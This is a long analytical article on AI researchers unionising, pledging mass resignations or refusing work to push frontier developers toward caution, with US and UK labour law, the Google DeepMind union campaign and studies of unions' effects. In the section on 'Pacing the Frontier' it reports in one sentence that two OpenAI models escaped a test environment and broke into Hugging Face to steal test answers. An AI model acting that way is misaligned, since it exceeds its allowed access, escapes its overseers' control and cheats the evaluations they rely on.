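Several commenters on the forum proposal doubt it. Many researchers enjoy working on the newest technology, and some left Google for companies such as OpenAI because they found Google too slow. The most worried may already have moved to a developer they consider safer, so a union elsewhere would represent the less worried people who stayed. Workers also strike far more often over dangers to themselves than over harm to outsiders, such as air pollution. Managers may stop hiring safety-minded applicants if they come to see them as troublemakers.

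The proposal's author replies that unions have a long tradition of stopping unsafe work, and can't think of a union that fought to speed work up. The author thinks workers don't need to be more cautious than managers, as long as a company that has to bargain is more cautious than one that doesn't.

That reply is convincing if a union can only block decisions, since a second party with a veto can delay a release but can't force one. But unions also make demands. Members who own shares might ask for bonuses tied to product launches, or lobby against a safety law that threatened their jobs. One commenter warns that a union more cautious than management could still do harm if it was less cautious than the politicians it lobbied.

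The July statement by senior employees, which the subscribers cite in their lawsuit, is some evidence of support for caution. Those employees would probably welcome a slowdown that bound everyone, though signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than going on strike.

### What American law allows

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers. A union can usually obtain an election by showing that 30% of the proposed bargaining unit supports it, and it wins with a majority of the votes cast.

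The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement on the employer's behalf to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or "responsibly direct" other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, decided in *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006) that people responsibly direct others only if the employer holds them accountable for the others' work. A senior researcher who suggests experiments to four colleagues could probably join a union, but a manager who decides their main duties or their bonuses could not. A researcher who directs 50 AI agents supervises no employees, so automation could make more researchers eligible to join, though it could also make them easier to replace.

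Courts also exclude managers who set company policy. This would probably rule out the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, so a union would lack some of the employees with the most influence over safety.

Once a union wins, the employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", though it doesn't have to agree to anything. The union may raise other subjects, but the employer can decline to discuss them, and the union breaks the law if it refuses to agree to a contract unless the employer gives in on one of them.

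A model's capabilities and release date almost certainly belong among those other subjects. The leading case is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee, and had dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. It distinguished three kinds of decision:

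- Advertising, financing and "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly, so the company can decide them alone.
- Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment, so the company must bargain.
- Closing part of a business costs jobs but depends on profits. The company must bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

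Deciding how powerful a model should be is close to the Court's example of product design. Working hours, however, are plainly about employment, and they can affect how soon a company releases a model. Suppose 20 people have to do 4,800 hours of safety testing before a release. They would finish in three weeks at 80 hours a week each, but would need five if the union won a limit of 48 hours. The company could then release the model two weeks later or hire more testers, but it could also cut the tests short.

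### Strikes and dangerous work in the United States

An American employer can answer a strike over pay or conditions by hiring permanent replacements. The rule comes from a remark by the Supreme Court in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a case the company lost because it had refused to take back union activists. Replaced strikers can return only when a suitable vacancy appears. If employees strike because the employer has broken labour law, the employer must give them their jobs back.

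Researchers with scarce skills have less reason than most workers to fear being replaced, but those on work visas who lose their jobs usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. Joining a strike doesn't itself break the terms of a visa.

Researchers who strike only to protect the public may have no legal protection. In 2004 the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about the heat in their nursing home, because their concern was for the residents and not their own working conditions. A developer could use the same argument against staff who refused to train a dangerous model.

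Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 also protects employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace. Legally, this is not a strike, so they can stop even if their union has promised not to strike.

The Supreme Court read this protection narrowly in *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974). Miners had walked out because the company brought back foremen who had falsified records of the mine's airflow. The Court held that the union needed objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear. AI researchers would find this difficult, because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. They would also have to show that the danger was at their own workplace, and a model that could help someone attack a power grid doesn't make the office where engineers trained it abnormally dangerous.

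### A more hopeful reading

Matt Bruenig, an American labour lawyer, thinks a union is more achievable than these obstacles suggest. After a writer set out many of them, Bruenig replied on X, disagreeing with most of the argument, and his reply brought the writer closer to thinking a union was possible.

Ordinary union contracts give some grounds for his optimism. Unions have long negotiated rules that allow dismissal only for a good reason, along with notice periods, severance pay and help for immigrant staff. An AI union could also ask for more pay in cash, or for shares to continue vesting (becoming the employee's to keep, usually in stages over several years) during a strike. These are terms of employment, so an American developer would have to discuss them.

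Ordinary job protections don't mention AI safety, but they make it less risky for employees to object. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares, whose employer can dismiss her at any time for almost any reason, could lose all of those shares by refusing an order. With protection against unfair dismissal, she would keep them unless the company could justify dismissing her. A union might therefore do more for safety by winning these protections first than by opening negotiations with a demand for a pause in AI development.

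### Recognition in Britain

British law makes recognition fairly easy to win but gives the union less to bargain over. The process has five steps:

1. The union writes to the employer, which has 10 working days to respond.
2. If the employer offers talks, the two sides have 20 working days to reach an agreement, or longer if both want it.
3. If the talks fail, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent public body. At least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must already be members. The government can lower this to 2%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026).
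4. The CAC settles who belongs to the unit if the two sides can't agree.
5. Staff usually vote, and the CAC orders recognition if the union wins.

Until April 2026, the union also needed "yes" votes from at least 40% of the whole unit, and it had to show at the start that most workers were likely to support it. A government notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), confirms that both requirements no longer apply. In a unit of 1,200 people, a union now needs 120 members to apply. If only 400 people vote, it can win with 201 votes, or 17% of the unit, whereas under the old rule it would have needed 480.

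The employer then has to negotiate only over "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Courts have interpreted those words quite broadly. The airline Jet2, which the CAC had ordered to recognise a pilots' union, refused to discuss most of the union's proposals on how it scheduled pilots' work. It argued that the law covered only promises that an individual pilot could enforce. In the Court of Appeal in 2017, Lord Justice Underhill saw nothing in the wording to support that limit. The court allowed the union's appeal and found most of the proposals open to bargaining, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd [2017] EWCA Civ 20*.

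By the same reasoning, AI staff could bargain over long hours before a launch. The judges did not decide whether a share scheme counts as pay, a question that matters to people who receive much of their income in shares.

British workers can lawfully strike over more subjects than their employer has to discuss, including other terms of employment, discipline and how managers allocate work. They are also better protected from dismissal than Americans when they strike. Since February 2026, dismissing someone for taking part in a protected strike has been automatically unfair, however long the strike lasts (Peninsula, *Trade union changes under ERA 2025 now in force*, 2026). The protection used to end after 12 weeks.

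### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to unionise a frontier developer, at Google DeepMind in London, grew out of anger over military work. In February 2025, Google removed from its website a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In late April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed a letter of protest. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes what followed.

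By 5 May, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) had voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only union members took part, so the result doesn't show how many DeepMind staff wanted a union. Google made the same point when it told Nolan there had been "no vote to unionize". The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Google asking for recognition. Their campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

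Google refused to recognise the union on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, a state-funded conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) notes that the offer delayed a legal process that could force recognition. The 20 working days for talks would have run out in mid-June unless the two sides extended them.

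In October, Liguori, who had taken part in the union campaign, went public about her resignation. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. She also published DeepMind's standard contract for researchers, which bans them for life from criticising the company. Staff challenged the clause because it could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google promised easier terms for new employees, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Steinhorn reports that by December the company was considering changing existing contracts too.

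The clearest gain for safety so far is that former researchers could speak more freely about dangers they had seen. Google gave way after a public resignation, without formal bargaining. Employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers more hesitant in dealing with the union.

On 2 November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, three days after unions gained a legal right of access to workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI. The two campaigns could conflict, because the CAC normally can't accept an application for recognition if the employer already recognises another union for any of the same workers. So far Google has given Prospect access but not recognition.

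The CWU and Unite applied to the CAC in November, and the ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote, although the law no longer sets a minimum level of support.

### How many people can vote?

Published figures for the number of staff involved range from about 1,000 to 1,200. In May, Nolan put it at around 1,000 and the CWU at over 1,000, while Steinhorn put it at 1,200 in December. The earlier figures may have been rounded down, and the office may also have grown. Stan gives a total of more than 7,000 for Google's British staff, which includes people who don't work for DeepMind.

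The number of eligible voters may differ from all of these because the two sides can disagree about who belongs in the unit. The CWU's technology branch and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, couldn't agree on how to treat managers among the foundation's British staff, so the case went to the CAC, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition* explains that people hired after the CAC receives an application can't vote on it either, which stops an employer from gaining a majority by hiring more staff. If DeepMind's office had 1,200 staff in November and the CAC excluded 100 managers, no more than 1,100 people could vote, even if the office had since grown to 1,300.

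### What Google would have to discuss

The table compares the campaign's main demands with what an employer would have to discuss after a union victory.

| Demand | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI | No duty | No duty |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No duty | No duty |
| Set up an independent ethics body | No duty | Probably no duty |
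| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Probably no duty | Arguable, since it concerns work assignments and discipline |

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google could negotiate over holidays and refuse to discuss its work for the Pentagon. Steinhorn reports that the company already argues that staff can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google could agree to a wider agenda, but the unions would have to persuade it by other means, such as bad publicity, the risk of resignations or a strike.

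A union would need to word its strike demands carefully. In 1977, BBC staff threatened to stop the FA Cup final being broadcast to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked them because the dispute was not about their employment. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that they could lawfully have gone on strike for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment one simply by proposing a new term. DeepMind staff who strike for a personal right to refuse military projects would still have a better case than staff who strike to end Google's contract with the Pentagon.

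Meeting every demand would mainly change what customers can do with Google's models. It would not slow the development of more capable models, though an ethics body might consider whether to slow it. It could also have little effect on military use, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have signed similar deals with the Pentagon.

A campaign in the United States might have different aims. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people there worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern could start a separate union movement. The employee also said that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to organising, partly because of concerns about centralised power in the company.

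### A right to refuse unsafe work

Suppose a union proposed this clause:

> An employee may decline to help train or release a model that has failed one of the company's own safety tests, until an independent reviewer has cleared it. The company will not dismiss, discipline or cut the pay of anyone who does so.

In the United States, the union could argue that the clause is a work rule because it limits whom the company may punish and for what. The company would reply that the clause interferes with product decisions. The union's argument is stronger because the company could still give the work to someone else. A clause that stopped the whole project would look much more like control over product design, and the company could probably refuse to bargain over it. The company could reject even the narrower clause after bargaining over it.

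In Britain, the company could refuse to discuss most of the clause, because a right to turn down work has little to do with pay, hours or holidays, even on the broad reading in the Jet2 case. It might have to discuss the promise not to cut anyone's pay. British law already gives some protection to employees who take reasonable steps to guard themselves or others against serious and imminent danger. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that "others" includes the public, in the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A researcher would find it much harder to show that the danger from a model was imminent.

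The clause's effect would depend on who refuses. Suppose that finishing the model would take 40 people eight weeks, and 10 of them decline. If the work divides evenly, the other 30 need almost 11 weeks. If the company moves 10 people over from another project, it loses only the time they need to learn the job. But if only three people know how to run the training system and all three decline, the project stops until the company finds or trains someone else.

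The company also writes the tests, so it could make them easier or call a bad result inconclusive. DeepMind could move the work to California, where the London agreement wouldn't apply. As with the parents in Hirschman's school, the most worried people would leave the project first, so those who remained might be less likely to notice the next problem.

A better version would require the company to tell its board and an outside regulator how many people had declined and why. A board that learned that 10 of 40 engineers had declined to work on a model would have a reason to ask questions before releasing it, even if the company had already replaced all 10.

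## What unions have done to innovation and safety in other industries

No frontier AI developer has yet had a recognised union, so evidence on what one might change comes from other industries. A researchers' union could reduce the danger from AI by slowing research, or by making a company take more care whatever its pace. Economists have studied both effects, but in different workplaces.

### What close votes can show

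Companies with unions differ from other companies in many ways. For example, workers may be more likely to vote for a union where managers are already cutting budgets, and those companies would probably have invented less anyway. Someone who simply compared companies with and without unions would wrongly attribute that decline to the union.

American union elections offer a way around this problem because a simple majority decides them. Suppose two factories have 201 voters each, and 101 vote for the union at the first and 100 at the second. Support is almost equal, but only the first factory gets a union. If many such pairs later diverge, the union is the most likely reason.

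Few elections are that close, so researchers also use results further from 50% and fit a line or curve to the outcomes on each side. If *Y* is a later outcome, such as the number of patents, and *v* is the union's share of the vote, the estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the threshold:

effect = (average *Y* as *v* falls to 50%) − (average *Y* as *v* rises to 50%)

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if neither side can tip a close election in its favour. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found signs that one side sometimes can. Close results favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, which runs the elections, and favoured unions otherwise. The method also can't show what happens when a union wins easily, as it might among researchers who were angry enough to organise.

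### Fewer patents after a union victory

In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?*, Bradley, Kim and Tian (2017) applied this method to 8,809 union elections held between 1980 and 2002, each with at least 100 voters. Unions won 36% of them. They matched the companies to their patents and measured each patent's quality by how often later patents cited it. Three years after the election, companies where the union had narrowly won had 8.7% fewer patents and 12.5% fewer citations per patent than companies where it had narrowly lost.

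Bradley and colleagues tested this result. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a made-up threshold in place of 50%, and the estimates clustered around zero. They found no clear sign of manipulated votes, and dropping companies that never patented anything made little difference. The exact percentages are less reliable. Most companies had no patents, so the economists added one to every count to take logarithms, and the 8.7% fall is therefore in "patents plus one" rather than in patents.

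They suggest three explanations. Companies spent less on research, possibly because they expected the union to claim part of any profit. Inventors who stayed produced fewer patents, and so did new recruits. More of the most productive inventors left, perhaps because unions narrow the gap between the highest and lowest pay. *Regression Discontinuity Aggregation* (2025) supports the point about pay with evidence from close union votes that new unions reduce wage inequality across an industry within a state.

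The evidence on research spending is mixed. Zhang's *Managerial incentives and earnings management* also compared narrow union wins and losses, but found that companies inflated their research expenses after a union won. This made profits look smaller and strengthened managers' position in pay talks. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) reports that unionised Italian companies were more likely to file patents, though this is only a correlation.

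If an AI developer's research slowed by 8.7%, 12 months of work would take about 13.1 months, a delay of roughly five weeks. A rival three months behind would not offset any of that delay unless the departing researchers joined it and sped it up. The developer could also move the work. Bradley and colleagues found that within two years of a union victory, companies did a smaller share of their inventing in the state where the union won.

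It is doubtful that the 8.7% figure applies to AI, because American unions recruited mainly manual workers, and scientists and engineers in private companies rarely joined. Bradley and colleagues argue that unions discourage invention partly because they protect people who fail without rewarding those who succeed, but AI researchers already receive large rewards in shares. Job protection alone may even speed up research. Bradley and colleagues cite Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), who found that American laws against dismissing people in bad faith increased innovation. A union that wins protection for researchers who object to dangerous work could therefore also make their employer more inventive.

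Even a real slowdown might not make AI safer. Researchers who work on safeguards would face the same pressures as those who work on capabilities, so both kinds of research could slow.

### Fewer deaths in unionised coal mines

The strongest evidence that unions make work safer comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries per hour worked at 2,635 union and non-union underground mines between 1993 and 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, age, productivity, district, and past injuries and penalties.

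Morantz examined injuries by type because companies can hide some more easily than others. A miner who fears dismissal may never report a sore back, but a death almost always reaches the records.

| Type of injury | Ease of leaving it out of the records | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Very hard | 65% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns, including deaths | Hard | 24% fewer |
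| All injuries | Moderate | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as strains | Easy | 35% more |

The pattern suggests that union mines were safer and also reported minor injuries more honestly. Plausible estimates of the reduction range from 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and from 29% to 83% for deaths. The range for deaths is much wider because only 353 miners died in the whole period.

This study doesn't use close votes, so its evidence of cause and effect is weaker. Union miners may have been older or more experienced, and Morantz couldn't adjust for that. But earlier research suggests that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make her estimates of unions' safety benefits too low. Among the 164 mines that gained or lost a union during the period, deaths were about 62% lower when the mines had a union, but traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower, which could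 be chance. Morantz trusts this comparison less because many of these mines were going through upheavals, such as a change of owner. Other researchers can't easily repeat her work because she isn't allowed to share the government's data on which mines had unions.

The safety benefit of unions was strongest at large mines and seems to have taken decades to appear. Studies of the 1970s found no such benefit, and some found more injuries at union mines. Traumatic injuries were about 8% lower at union mines in 1993–1998 and more than 30% lower afterwards. Morantz favours the explanation that the United Mine Workers of America needed years to train members to use their powers well. The union's safety committees inspected mines, accompanied government inspectors and could close a dangerous section in extreme cases.

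Unions can also make safety laws more effective. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2014) compares workplaces where unions narrowly won votes with those where they narrowly lost. Government safety inspectors visited more often and cited more violations where unions won. AI has no comparable inspection system for a union to strengthen. A new union at an AI developer would also have far less time to learn than the miners had.

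### Workers on the board

Workers can also influence a company from its board. German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the executives and often decides whether to approve large investments. Until 1994, almost all stock corporations, one of the country's main types of company, had to let workers elect at least a third of the board's members. A reform then ended this requirement for companies with up to 500 employees that incorporated on or after 10 August that year. Older companies had to keep their worker directors.

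*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies that incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those that did so in the two years after. This is like comparing close votes, with a date in place of the 50% line. Politicians had agreed on the cutoff at the last minute, so founders had little chance to time their incorporation around it. As a check, the paper made the same comparison among companies of a legal type that the reform didn't affect.

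Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. In the simplest comparisons, Jäger and colleagues could rule out a rise of more than about 4% in what a company paid similar workers. They also found no fall in investment. Companies with worker directors owned more equipment, buildings and other fixed assets per employee, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. Companies with and without worker directors had similar profits and survival rates.

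Later studies have mostly had similar results. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examined a French law that gave workers one or two board seats at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Fewer people left their jobs, companies used fewer temporary contracts, and performance did not suffer. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that French worker directors had limited access to the committees where boards do much of their work. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) attributes the small effects of worker directors partly to shareholders almost always being able to outvote them, and treats the effect on innovation as an open question.

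Worker directors might have more influence if they held more seats. *Sustainable corporate boards with employee representation* cites two German studies in which companies lost value when workers held half the board seats. That suggests these directors changed something, but they may have affected staffing or pay rather than safety.

None of this suggests that a few worker directors would slow an AI developer down. They might still help by telling the rest of the board about a failed safety test that executives had played down. The German study can't show whether this happens, because it didn't measure safety and left out companies whose main business is scientific research.

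### Risks to workers and risks to the public

Miners who demand better ventilation are protecting their own lives, but the harm from AI would fall mostly on people outside the company. AI researchers would also die in a global catastrophe, but each would bear only a small part of the total harm and may own shares worth a fortune.

Suppose a precaution at a mine costs each miner $500 in lost pay and lowers that miner's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more, which makes the reduction worth at least $1,000 to each miner, so even a selfish miner should support the precaution. Now suppose that delaying an AI model costs each researcher $50,000 in share value and lowers the risk of human extinction by the same 1 in 10,000. Each researcher's own gain in safety is again worth about $1,000, only 2% of what the delay costs them,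 but worldwide the delay saves an expected 800,000 lives. A union of AI researchers therefore couldn't rely on self-interest as a miners' union can, and would need members willing to make a large sacrifice for strangers.

Unions do sometimes protect the public. The California Nurses Association, for example, campaigned for a 1999 law that limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) estimated that surgical deaths would have been 14% lower in New Jersey and 11% lower in Pennsylvania if hospitals there had matched California's staffing. But Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) compared Californian hospitals before and after the law, and found no clear improvement in patient safety at those the law had forced to hire more nurses.

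The nurses had a personal reason to want the law, since caring for fewer patients is less exhausting. AI staff have a similar interest in longer testing periods, which could spare them 80-hour weeks before a launch, but not in cancelling a profitable model.

A nurses' strike can also hurt the people the union wants to protect. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner (2012) found that deaths among patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State were about 18% higher than normal. A strike at an AI developer could be similarly dangerous if it included the staff who monitor models already on sale for misuse. A union could avoid this by keeping those staff at work and stopping only the training of new models.

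*Impacts of Unionization on Employment, Product Quality and Productivity* (Sojourner, Town and colleagues, 2012) compared American nursing homes where unions narrowly won elections with those where they narrowly lost. Homes employed fewer staff after a union won. The quality of care did not decline, but residents were not measurably safer either.

The coal miners' union has also opposed measures that would have protected the public. In 2015 the United Mine Workers sued to block the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power stations. The union objected that the plan would destroy thousands of jobs without much reducing global emissions. The government estimated that by 2030 the plan would prevent up to 3,600 early deaths a year, mostly by reducing other pollution from the same chimneys. By comparison, about 20 underground miners died each year in Morantz's data.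 The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and it never took effect.

AI researchers could make the same argument against a limit on their own employer, since rivals abroad would carry on. The miners' union softened its position in 2021, saying it would accept a move away from coal if the government provided new jobs and replaced miners' lost wages. Staff might resist a pause in AI development less if they kept their salaries and their shares continued to vest.

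## Refusing, resigning and petitioning without a union

AI researchers have put pressure on their employers many times without a union. They have five main ways to do it:

- In an open letter, employees publish a demand and sign it, sometimes anonymously.
- By refusing particular work, such as a military project, an employee can object and keep the job.
- By resigning, an employee withdraws from all of the company's work.
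- In a public warning, a current or former employee tells outsiders about a danger.
- In a conditional pledge, employees promise to leave or stop work together, but only if enough colleagues do the same.

In Hirschman's terms, the first two are voice and resignation is exit. A pledge uses the threat of exit to make voice stronger.

Refusal works best when few other people can do the job. In early 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers. Google needed the feature for sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed it, but Google eventually found people to build it and now sells an air-gapped cloud service to governments.

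### Why resigning alone achieves little

A threat to resign gives an employee leverage only until she carries it out. Managers can keep a valued researcher by agreeing to an extra safety test, but agreeing after she has left won't bring her back. If they refuse and she stays, they will take her next threat less seriously.

She also has little financial leverage on her own. Suppose that losing one researcher costs a developer $3 million in recruitment and delay, and the safeguard she wants costs $50 million, so the developer will let her go. Losing 40 researchers at once would cost at least $120 million, which would make the safeguard cheaper.

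Persuading 40 people to leave is difficult even if they all think the race is dangerous. Researchers at Google DeepMind may stay because they think it is more responsible than Meta. Researchers at OpenAI may think their company is more responsible than DeepMind, and researchers at Anthropic may think theirs is more responsible than OpenAI. Each group then has a reason to keep working so that a company it considers less careful doesn't get ahead.

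### A pledge to leave together

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, and some of them sign a pledge to resign once 40 have signed. Nobody has to leave until the 40th signature, which commits all 40, so nobody risks leaving alone. Managers who see the total approaching 40 have a reason to negotiate.

A pledge still lets people leave the sacrifice to others. One researcher's signature changes the outcome only if exactly 39 colleagues sign. If she expects 60 to sign, she can keep her job and let them act without her.

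A pledge that most researchers support can also fail because of visas and unvested shares. Suppose 60 of the 100 agree with it. Fifteen are on work visas and can't risk losing their sponsor, which leaves 45. Ten more are waiting for shares to vest, which leaves 35, five fewer than the pledge needs. Those shares can be worth a great deal, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers.

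Some people who sign will also change their minds. The table is based on a 90% chance that each signer keeps the promise, whatever the others do.

| Signatures | Average number who would leave | Chance that at least 40 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 1.5% |
| 45 | 40.5 | 71% |
| 50 | 45 | 99% |

Organisers therefore need a good margin above the threshold. In practice the margin would have to be bigger than the table suggests, because people watch what their colleagues do, and a few who stay could persuade many more to stay.

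If the red line, the event that triggers the pledge, is vague, people may disagree about whether the company has crossed it. If 50 people promise to leave when the company "acts recklessly", 30 may decide that it has and 20 that it hasn't, so nobody goes. A precise line is easier for the company to evade. If the trigger is releasing a model that failed a particular test, the company can change the test. The event also has to be serious enough for people to give up millions of dollars over it, but not so serious that leaving comes too late to help. An independent referee could decide whether the company had crossed the line, but everyone would have to trust the referee.

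Confidential signing would help people who fear their managers' reaction. An outside organisation could hold the names and publish only the total until it reached 40. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, uses a similar method, connecting victims only when more than one names the same attacker. The organisation would still have to check that each signatory worked for the developer, and doing this through work email might expose them.

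*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge for researchers at seven developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. They would stop advancing AI models for a fixed number of months instead of resigning. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first establish which terms researchers might accept. A website would then show the number of pledges at each company without naming the company, and people could withdraw if their circumstances changed.

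This version requires a smaller sacrifice, and it reduces the offset because rivals' staff would stop too. But it needs people to take part at companies where few seem worried. A commenter on the proposal estimates that the less trustworthy developers are two to five months behind the leaders. If those developers carried on, a 12-month stoppage at the leading companies would delay a dangerous capability by no more than five months.

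The pledge could be informative even if nobody stopped work. If many researchers signed, governments would see that they were willing to make sacrifices for caution, which an ordinary open letter can't show. If very few signed, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself, though it might only mean that people were afraid to sign.

### What staff have won so far

No pledge of this kind has yet been triggered at a frontier developer. The table compares what employees have achieved by other means.

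| Action | Demand | Number taking part | Company's response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff oppose Project Maven, 2018 | End a Pentagon contract and stay out of warfare | Over 4,000 signed; about 12 resigned | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons | Pledge lasted until February 2025 |
| Safety staff leave OpenAI, 2024 | Mostly, to give safety more priority | About half of the safety staff | Disbanded its long-term safety team; dropped a ban on criticism by former staff | Former staff still speak out |
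| Google and OpenAI staff write about military AI, February 2026 | Limit surveillance and autonomous weapons | Hundreds | OpenAI said its Pentagon deal had such limits; Google later accepted "any lawful purpose" | Not at Google |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help to prepare for a possible slowdown | 1,324 by early August | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | No known reversal |
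| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, September 2026 | End the race | One; two colleagues agreed publicly | Chief executive called for slower progress four days later | Development continued |
| Three dismissed researchers write to OpenAI, October 2026 | Keep outside auditors and open discussion of safety | Three | Defended the dismissals | No known concession |

Project Maven used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The protesters asked Google to cancel its part in the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". They made up about 5% of the workforce and won within months.

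The concession cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, less than a hundredth of a percent of its parent company's annual revenue, although managers hoped for much more military work later. The Pentagon carried on with Maven through other contractors, including Palantir, so although the protest changed what Google did, it probably had little effect on how the military used AI.

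As military work became more valuable, Google returned to it. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government. More than 600 employees protested in April 2026, but they didn't stop the agreement on classified work. Google was able to remove its 2018 pledge because the pledge was a company policy. If the staff had won the same promise in a union contract, Google would have needed the union's agreement to drop it before the contract ended.

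An open letter can also help employees find out what their colleagues think. The Google and OpenAI staff who wrote about military AI in February 2026 feared that the government was pressing each company by suggesting that the others would give in. They wanted to show one another where they stood, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But managers at a rival company can still give in, even if their employees agree with the letter.

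### A letter that the executives signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that subscribers later cited in their antitrust lawsuit. The statement followed a security breach at OpenAI in which two of the company's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, as Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

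The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow frontier development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

Their executives mostly agreed. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz counts signatories as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. He notes that SpaceX's AI division was absent.

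Even with executives on the list, many employees were cautious about signing. Of the 1,134 people who signed by the end of the first day, 267 withheld their names, according to a saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

The executives' signatures gave the statement more weight with the government but made it a poor test of employees' leverage. Staff and managers were asking for something that required no sacrifice from their companies at the time. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording was right because it attracted so many signatures. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, complained that it understated the danger. Both may be correct, since a blunter statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

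The idea of joint restraint did spread. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to reduce the risk of catastrophe, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### Resignations over safety

About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder reported that at least seven people working on the risks of artificial general intelligence left in the months after November 2023, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

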